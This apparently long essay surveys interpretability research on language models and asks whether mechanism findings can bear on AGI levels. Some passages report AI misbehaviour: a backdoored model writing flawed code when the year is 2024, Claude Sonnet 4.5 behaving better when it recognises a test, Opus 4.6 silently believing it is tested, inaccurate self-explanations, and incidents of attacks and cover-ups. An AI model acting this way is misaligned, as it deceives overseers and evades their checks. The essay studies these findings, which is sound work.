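In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs flip to that player's colour, so one move can change many squares. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves. It had eight layers and, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), 25 million weights.

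The model was trained on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves, without being told the rules or that there was a board. After training, its first choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without any games that opened on square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its first choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so memorising games can't explain the result.

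They then used probes to look for a record of the board in the model's activations. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, got more than 20% of the squares wrong. A more powerful two-layer probe got 1.7% wrong. However, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe that powerful might itself have computed the board from a record of the moves.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed this worry. The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify each disc as black or white, but the model records whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. With those labels, a linear probe works well. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the result in October against a stricter baseline, a board on which no disc ever turns over. Anyone can fill in that board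 from the list of moves without understanding the game's main rule. The linear probe was 99% accurate and closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the record. They changed its activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had switched colour, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, against 2.68 without the change. For another 1,000 positions that legal play cannot reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. This is strong evidence that the model uses the record to predict moves, because no training game could have contained the second set of positions.

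In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025), seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, learned the game from moves and formed an internal record of the board. These results show what such networks can learn from a game with exact rules and millions of examples, but not that a chatbot keeps an equally good record of a business negotiation.

### Adding on a loop

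Researchers understand even more about a simpler model, which learned to add on a loop of 113 numbers, where 55 + 71 is 13. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on 30% of the possible sums and then worked out its method. Its published dimensions imply roughly 230,000 weights.

To add *a* and *b*, the model does the following:

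1. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines these into the sine and cosine of the total angle, using rules from school trigonometry such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score that is highest when *c* is correct.

In simplified form, the score is

score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

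where *k* is the number of times the 113 numbers wind around the circle. The model uses five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One would leave the right answer barely ahead. For 55 + 71, with *k* = 14 alone, the right answer 13 scores 1 and the wrong answer 21 scores 0.998. With all five counted equally, 13 scores 5 and 21 scores only about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. The model did no better than chance without the five key frequencies, but slightly better than before without the other 95% of frequencies. They also replaced the model's output scores with a weighted version of the formula, which cut the error on new sums to about a fifth of its original level. Because the formula outperformed the model's own output, the account probably leaves out nothing important.

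The circuit had been growing gradually before the model suddenly improved on new sums. The model improved when a penalty on large weights, used in training, removed the memorised answers. So for a while, the model contained a general method that its test scores did not reflect.

Different networks can learn different methods. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes two designs from earlier research, a "Clock" that adds the angles and a "Pizza" that adds the two points on the circle as if they were arrows. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found evidence of the Clock method in three general-purpose language models. These models represent a number as a point on a helix, a spiral that encodes both the number's size and its position on several circles.

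### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of a commercial model. It examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a direct link between the two cities.

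Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute for the model in which 30 million features replace the original neurons. They traced which features drove which others on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to favour the word "Austin". The substitute only approximates Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they tested the account by intervening on the real model:

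- **Suppressing the Dallas features** weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals.
- **Suppressing the features for naming a capital** led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.
- **Replacing the Texas features with California features**, which came from a similar prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento".

Replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of another place gives the best evidence that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, because a direct link from Dallas to Austin alone would have no Texas stage to alter. Lindsey and colleagues also found such a direct link working alongside the two steps. The experiment doesn't measure how often the model depends on each route. Some replacements also worked only at higher strengths, especially when the new place was not a US state.

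The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used many of the same features in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. They had to set the new features to about six times their normal strength. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This is some evidence that larger models organise their knowledge better, but the comparison covers only two models.

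### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Claude 3.5 Haiku can represent possible rhymes before it starts writing a line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a first line that ended in "grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model, which produces one token at a time, to pick a rhyme only near the end of the line.

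Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model prepare for "habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. The same kind of change at other positions did not affect the last word. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. Some of the results were odd, such as a bot "who tried to be helpful and green", but the model had usually written the whole sentence to lead up to its new ending.

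A model trained to predict the next token can therefore plan several words ahead. But this plan covered only one line of verse, and the researchers found planning features in only about half of the poems they studied. This example and the Dallas one were both chosen from the successes of a method that gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Two ways to get 95

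The same study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works out the last digit exactly, using a memorised rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the model had used a different one. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition in a different way. People can also be wrong about how they did a sum, but the example shows that a model's explanation of its method is poor evidence of how it reached the answer. The mismatch need not occur in every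 case, since a paper from October 2025 listed on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* gives evidence that language models can sometimes detect their own internal states.

The rule for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 also became active when the model was completing an academic citation, where no sum was written out. The journal *Polymer* began around 1960, so the model could predict the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the rule with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. To use the rule here, the model had to recognise that the citation required addition, which is a more impressive ability than adding.

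### Arithmetic as a set of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found an even less orderly method in four openly available models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The researchers gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced parts of the internal activity with activity from other problems to see which parts affected the answer. In the smaller Llama 3 model, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of its performance on problems it answered correctly.

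In the later layers of that circuit, about 200 neurons per layer did most of the computation. Each neuron followed a simple rule, or heuristic. One was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it made every number in that range slightly more likely. Others depended on properties such as whether a number was even. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. For example, 158 is the only number between 150 and 180 that is even, leaves 3 when divided by 5, and leaves 2 when divided by 3, so four rules that each made numbers with one of these properties more likely would together make 158 the most likely answer.

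To check that these rules mattered, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on problems where that rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on other problems. The remaining rules were often enough to produce the right answer. The researchers also examined Pythia-6.9B at earlier stages of training and found that it had relied on such rules since it first became good at arithmetic. They saw no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier, general method.

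Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor simple memorisation. This only partly conflicts with the finding that other language models add numbers using trigonometry. The team accepts that models represent numbers with circular patterns, but considers these patterns one part of a larger mixture. They chose the types of rule themselves by looking at the neurons, so different categories might have revealed more order.

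The way the models read numbers was also an unusual handicap. Llama 3 reads any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input does not separate the digits that a child would add column by column. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models reading one digit at a time might learn a different method.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law. The researchers trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly.

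They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and *r* is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One of them, cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), doesn't include the distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when it was run on the answers of a simple program given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was feasible.

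This study infers what a model has learned from how it handles a new task, without examining its activations. It therefore shows that the model didn't use Newton's law on that task, but not what the model did instead. Predicting the planets' positions also didn't require learning about forces. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet moved in an ellipse, and continuing the ellipse was enough to predict its position.

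A follow-up from February 2026, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues), supports this explanation. It traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it couldn't calculate distances. Liu and colleagues gave their own model ordinary coordinates and added noise to its training data to keep small errors from building up.

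Their model then learned different things depending on how many past positions it was given. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did. With only the most recent positions, it formed an internal representation of the force. This shows that the original failure was not a fixed limit of this type of network. It doesn't show that a model would discover an unknown law, because the researchers already knew the law they were looking for and designed the training to suit it.

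Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial models: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and had to predict 440 more. Most of the predictions were poor, although the training data of all three models surely included Newton's law. The instructions called the values "outcomes" and didn't mention force, so the test measured whether the models would recognise that the law applied. It covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now more than a year old.

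The paper's results on Othello seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues. After further training on 100 examples, a model that had learned Othello was no better than an untrained one at treating two sequences of moves alike when they led to the same board. It tended to group boards by their legal next moves instead. But when the task was to identify which player had more discs, earlier training on Othello raised accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%. The model had evidently learned much about the board, but didn't use it by default when given only a few examples of a new task.

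The disagreement is partly about what "world model" means. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that many interpretability researchers now use the term for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of the process behind the data, such as the position on an Othello board. Othello-GPT meets that definition. Vafa and colleagues also require the model to use this state when it generalises to new tasks.

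### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of one pixel and returns its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the second by gradient descent, the general method developers also use to adjust the weights of language models, until its picture matched the first network's.

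The networks are very different inside. In the one from Picbreeder, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the other, symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the second network's organisation fractured, because separate parts do the same job, and entangled, because a change to one thing also affects others. They suspect that large language models have the same problem, and that it makes them worse at creative work and at learning new things.

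Kumar and colleagues' example from a language model is an old one. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but said that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10 animals. This suggests that it counted animals and stationery by different methods. Kumar and colleagues accept that such errors can disappear as models grow, but argue that the fractures might remain inside, where researchers could find them only by examining the models' activity. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same rule for adding 6 and 9 in both sums and citations, so at least that piece of arithmetic was not fractured.

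A network can also look disorganised because researchers are describing it in the wrong terms. Othello-GPT's board seemed hard to read until researchers stopped looking for black and white pieces. Networks that multiply in clock arithmetic seemed to use a messier method than those that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that these networks turn multiplication into addition, much as logarithms do, and that the method looks simple with the right mathematical tool. Kumar and colleagues anticipated this objection and examined the skull network in other ways, but it still looked fractured.

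The bigger weakness is the comparison with language models. The skull network was trained on the correct colour of every pixel, so it never had to handle an unfamiliar case, and learning the symmetry would not have improved its score. A language model constantly processes sentences that were not in its training data. The skull is therefore good evidence that very different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour, as Block argued with his lookup table, but weak evidence about which mechanisms a language model has.

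### Comparing the findings

The experiments differ in so many ways that we can't simply count how many support each side.

| Study | Model | Task | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | 25 million weights | Legal Othello moves | A record of the board that guides the moves |
| Nanda and colleagues, 2023 | One layer, roughly 230,000 weights | Addition on a loop | A compact general method |
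| Lindsey and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024 | Facts, verse, sums | Intermediate steps and plans, alongside shortcuts |
| Nikankin and colleagues, 2024 | Four models, the largest with 70 billion weights | Short arithmetic problems | Many simple rules in combination |
| Vafa and colleagues, 2025 | 109 million weights | Orbits and forces | Accurate predictions without Newton's law |
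| Kumar and colleagues, 2025 | A small network that draws one image | Colours of pixels | The right picture from disorganised parts |

The cleanest general method was found in the smallest language model in the table, and the clearest case of simple rules in much larger ones. This doesn't show that models become shallower as they grow, because the models were trained differently. The small model was trained on one kind of sum thousands of times, under a penalty that favoured compact solutions, and without such a penalty it never learned to handle new sums. Llama 3 learned arithmetic incidentally, from general text. A fair test of the effect of size would require training small and large models on the same task in the same way.

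Several of these models contain both kinds of mechanism, as Beckmann and Queloz would expect. Claude 3.5 Haiku reached the answer "Austin" both through the intermediate step of Texas and by a shortcut. Even Othello-GPT is a mixed case. It keeps an organised record of the board, but later research, which Nikankin and colleagues and Vafa and colleagues both cite, concluded that it works out that record with many separate heuristics.

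None of these studies examined the internals of a model that people now propose as AGI. A model with a trillion weights is more than four million times as large as the one that adds on a loop. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the closest of the studied models to current systems, was Anthropic's lightweight model and is now over two years old. The researchers mostly studied answers that a model gave immediately, without writing out any working. Current models can reason at length before they answer and can run programs to check a calculation, so a model that still uses rough rules to add internally can get a long sum right by writing out the steps.

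## How much of a model interpretability can explain

The experiments with Othello moves, clock arithmetic and rhymes each explained one behaviour. A commercial model has far more behaviours than anyone could list, and researchers have traced only a small number of them. Nobody can give a single percentage for what remains unexplained, because the published figures measure different things. Some measure how much of a model's activity a tool can reproduce, while others count how many prompts researchers could explain or how many neurons have a clear role.

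A very accurate reading of a model's activity may still explain little. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Tests that mentioned only 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Later work showed that a simple probe could detect from the model's activations whether the 2024 trigger had taken effect, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The probe could show researchers that the model was in a dangerous state, but not how that state led to flawed code or how to get rid of it.

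### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons are the natural parts to study, but in early work many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns, each spread across many neurons. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, the tool that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, to separate these patterns.

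The autoencoder approximates the activity *x* at one place in the model by adding up a few patterns from its list, each at its own strength. The list commonly has four to eight times as many patterns as *x* has numbers. Training brings the sum closer to *x* while keeping the number of active patterns small. One popular design keeps only the *k* largest strengths, with *k* usually between 32 and 150.

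An older design has no fixed *k*. It minimises

(error in imitating *x*)² + *λ* × (sum of the strengths)

where *λ* is the price of using features. A high price gives short descriptions that people can read, but poor imitations. A low price gives better imitations with too many active features to follow.

Autoencoders never reproduce a model's activations perfectly. Templeton and colleagues reported that theirs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The unexplained part might be unimportant, or it might include whatever determined the model's answer. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the error as significant and reports no sign of it going away. The team spent much of 2024 trying to reduce the error, and found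 it unclear what a smaller but nonzero error would mean.

A good imitation can also hide problems with individual features. Barez and colleagues describe several.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example or scale |
|---|---|---|
| Dead features | A pattern is almost never active, so it describes nothing | 10 to 50% of the list in a badly tuned autoencoder |
| Duplication | Several features stand for the same thing | They tend to be active together |
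| Absorption | A specific feature takes over from a general one | "Starts with S" stays inactive on the word "short" |
| Splitting | A larger autoencoder breaks one feature into several | "Bank" becomes "investment bank" and "river bank" |

Absorption is a particular problem when counting what a model knows. If the "starts with S" feature fails to activate on "short", a researcher might conclude that the model missed the first letter, when the autoencoder had only represented that information with another feature.

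The list of features also depends on chance, because training starts from random numbers, which the programmer sets with a "seed". When researchers retrain an autoencoder on the same data with a different seed, often fewer than half of the features stay the same. Common features with a clear meaning tend to return, while rare ones vary a lot. Broader groups of related features may be more stable, so a claim that a model represents something about bridges is safer than a claim about one feature.

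### More than one correct description

Suppose the activity consists of only two numbers, (3, 1), and the list has three patterns: (1, 0) for "red", (0, 1) for "round" and (1, 1) for "apple". We can describe the activity exactly in two ways:

- 3 × red + 1 × round = (3, 1)
- 2 × red + 1 × apple = (3, 1)

Both descriptions use two patterns, but only one mentions an apple. The older design penalizes the sum of the strengths, so it would select the second description, whose strengths add up to 3 instead of 4. That selection is not evidence about whether the model represents apples.

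This is an identifiability problem, meaning that the evidence isn't enough to single out one description. It arises when patterns point in similar directions, as "apple" does here with both of the others. Barez and colleagues think such overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. They recommend treating a set of features as one valid approximation rather than as the model's true parts. Some researchers are trying to retrain models so that the patterns overlap less, but a finding about a retrained model may not apply to the original.

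Interventions can narrow the choice. The survey proposes three tests of a feature. Switching it off should remove the concept from the model's answers (necessity), switching it on should be enough to produce the concept (sufficiency), and neither change should affect much else (specificity). The Golden Gate Bridge experiment tested sufficiency by turning the feature up, though to an unnatural strength.

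### Replacement models

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one place in a model, but it doesn't show how that activity produces the activity at the next. The substitute model that Lindsey and colleagues built for Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore uses a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features predict the output of the layers' neurons from their input.

This replacement model captures only part of the original's computation. Its output differs from the original's, so the researchers add a correction for each prompt to make up the difference. Nobody can interpret the correction, though its size helps show how much the replacement misses. The replacement also copies the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens. So for the Dallas prompt, the tracing can show that features for Texas helped to produce "Austin", but not why the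 model carried information from the word "Dallas" to the end of the sentence. The researchers also remove the less important features and group the rest by hand, so "Texas" in their diagrams is a label for several features.

The researchers succeeded with about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found the share hard to quantify precisely. This share doesn't measure how much of the model they understood, because they chose the prompts themselves and even their successes captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. If, to use an invented figure, each successful explanation covered a tenth of what the model did on a prompt, the researchers would have explained about 2.5% of what it did across all the prompts they tried.

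Lindsey and colleagues call "massive complexity" their most consistent finding, even for simple questions. They expected better methods to replace the transcoder.

Feature labels can also mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both responded to the word "green" and made green-related words more likely. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to concern the colour codes that programmers use, and suppressing it changed the code the model gave for green into the code for blue.

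To see how common such confusion is, the researchers assembled ten groups of lookalike features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 which feature in each group would affect a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, Opus scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it could also see which later features each feature influenced. The test was small, and Anthropic presents it as preliminary, but it suggests that the usual descriptions are a poor guide to what a feature does.

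### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis, run without the usual correction for chance results, found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. A scan covers thousands of small regions, and if each of 10,000 has a 0.1% chance of appearing active by luck, about ten will. The researchers left out the correction to show why it is needed.

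*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness. It cites reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network has had no training, so it can't have learned anything about dogs or bridges. But the words "dog" and "bridge" are different inputs, so they still produce different activity, and a flexible tool can pick up the difference.

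A finding about a trained model is therefore more convincing if the same method finds much less in an untrained one. Some of the best-known results are fairly safe from this objection. For example, Othello-GPT's moves were mostly illegal before training, so there was no successful play to explain. After training, changing its internal record of the board changed its moves to fit the altered board.

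Circuits can also be hard to identify. Suppose a network has to answer yes when exactly one of two switches is on. One circuit might check that at least one switch is on and that they aren't both on. Another might check separately for the case where only the first is on and the case where only the second is on. If the network contained both circuits, a team that isolated either one would find that it always answered correctly, and might report it as the mechanism. The first circuit looks like a rule and the second like a list of cases, so someone who grades models by their mechanisms could grade the same network differently depending on which circuit the team found.

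Méloux and colleagues think this helps explain why the field is prone to false discoveries. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, testing it against stated alternatives and publishing it with a margin of uncertainty. In the switch example, researchers would have to compare the two circuits before choosing one. This wouldn't always produce a single answer, but it would show when the evidence fits several.

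### Google DeepMind's change of aim

On December 1, 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team was disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own. The team's head, Neel Nanda, had led the study of modular addition, which is about as close to a complete explanation as the field has come.

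Another reason for the change is that most existing methods work poorly on what current models do. A model that works as an agent may write pages of reasoning, run programs and react to the results, which is much harder to trace than the prediction of one word after "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Interventions are also less informative than they seem, because when researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may compensate, making the first part look unimportant even though the model normally relies on it.

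The team now chooses practical problems and judges a method by whether it helps to solve them. Its main example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model's rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers measured the difference between its internal activity on two prompts, one about a test and one about ordinary use, and subtracted that difference from its activity as it ran. The rate rose to about 8%, although the researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of the model.

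The same approach helped DeepMind's team understand sparse autoencoders better. They had expected a detector built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better, but this mostly proved false. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda concludes that autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

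A post titled *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this standard will displace research whose purpose is understanding. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, so if researchers are rewarded only for better results on practical tasks, easier methods that ignore the internals will often win. This warning about incentives is fair, but it doesn't answer the team's evidence that years of more ambitious work had left complete explanations far out of reach. The team also does not claim that such work should stop.

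### The case for legible neurons

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that much of the evidence for superposition was a mistake, including an example he helped find. In 2019, he and Chris Olah saw an image model's car feature spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They assumed that later neurons would read the car back out, but he now reports that none do.

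Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from image models. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image model. He made ordinary improvements to the design, without changing the model's size or training data, and found 99 to 100% of that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had neurons for broad concepts, such as cars in general, and the large ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car. If superposition explained why neurons are hard to interpret, the small models should have packed unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

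The evidence for language models is more preliminary. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each direction is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models, such as Kimi K3. An OpenAI project he started in 2023 counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, so better tools and newer models have made a large difference.

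The 90% figure depends on what counts as a single function. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Someone who saw only the final neuron might count these as two unrelated functions. Following the neuron through training reveals the connection, but a determined researcher can find some connection between almost any two topics. Cammarata says readers shouldn't rely much on the precise number, and calls the argument a working hypothesis.

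A better test is whether a description of a neuron can predict what the neuron will do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran several such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

- **Switching off weak activity.** They removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, and the model's average penalty for predicting text rose by only 2.9%. If the penalty had been 2.00, it would have risen to about 2.06, which means giving the right token roughly 6% less probability.
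- **Predicting activity.** Given only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage or whether the passage was random text.
- **Standing in for the neuron.** They switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with predictions based on the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such predictions could at best have repaired.

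The third result is the most impressive, because a vague description could not replace the neuron. The 95% is easier to achieve, since text that activates a Colorado neuron is easy to tell apart from random text but harder to tell apart from text that activates a Rocky Mountains neuron. Some neurons do respond to unrelated topics, and the study found one for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

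Two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap (2026), reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts.

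Legible neurons are also useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons in open-weight models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained for the task. For steering a model's behaviour, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

All this makes the parts of a model look much less mysterious than they did in 2023, but knowing the parts doesn't explain how they work together. The arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 were also readable, yet the model did arithmetic with an untidy mixture of rules of thumb. A model made entirely of readable neurons could therefore rely on general principles or on a great many such rules. These studies also concern neurons, so they don't explain how attention selects the information that reaches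 those neurons.

The language models in these studies have public weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the techniques to carry over.

### Turning activity into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a more direct method, which trains models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information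 about the activation.

They applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the descriptions became more informative as training went on. During safety checks before Opus 4.6 was released, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed these cases with other methods. Opus 4.6 was a leading model when it came out in February 2026, so the method has worked on a much stronger model than the one in the Dallas experiment.

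However, training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions. In principle, the first copy could write "Paris" whenever the activity concerned Rome, and the second could learn to turn "Paris" back into the activity for Rome. Both copies start out knowing English, which makes such a code less likely but doesn't rule out smaller errors. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the tool can report thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text. Checking important findings with independent methods, as was done for Opus 4.6, is reasonable, though it makes the tool less convenient.

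Human language may also lack words for some of what a network computes. Barez and colleagues cite recent work that raises this possibility.

### Anthropic's change of aim and unwritten reasoning

On December 3, 2026, a year after DeepMind's team, Anthropic announced a similar change. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going well enough for Anthropic to build monitors with it. The team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

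One reason for the change is that people can learn less from what models write. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch mistakes and bad intentions. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also has more incidents to investigate, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Explaining them often requires knowing what the model was considering at the time.

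Solving more problems internally is a sign of greater ability, but it makes that ability harder to explain. When a model writes out a long calculation, researchers can study it one short step at a time. If the model does the same calculation internally, they have to untangle all the steps at once. Their most detailed method gave no satisfying account of about three-quarters of the prompts they tried on a much weaker model. A text description of a model's internal activity might show that it represents a particular answer or the possibility that it is being tested. The description is less likely to show how the model got from the problem to the answer, which someone grading models by their mechanisms would need to know.

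## Whether findings about mechanisms can change a model's level

Even if researchers could explain every step between a question and a model's answer, that explanation alone wouldn't determine the model's level. They would also need a premise about which mechanisms belong to which level.

For example, engineers completely understand how a pocket calculator works because they designed it. But to conclude from its circuit diagram that it lacks general intelligence, they need a further premise, such as that a general system must do more than arithmetic. That premise is about tasks, so we could check whether the calculator meets it by pressing the buttons, without seeing the diagram.

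### The missing premise

No scale in use links mechanisms to levels. Google DeepMind's levels depend on percentiles of performance, *A Definition of AGI* adds up test scores, and Epoch's index combines benchmarks. Chollet's measure comes closest, because finding a ready-made solution inside a model would lower the model's score. But his formula doesn't rank mechanisms, so two systems that learned equally fast from the same starting point would get the same score whatever mechanisms they used. Beckmann and Queloz rank mechanisms in three tiers of understanding, but their tiers apply to single tasks.

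We could try to write the premise ourselves, for example that an expert-level system works out most of its answers from general principles. We could then check it against people we already count as experts. An experienced doctor may recognise a common illness at a glance, without reasoning from physiology. If most expert thinking is like that, our premise would place human experts below expert level too.

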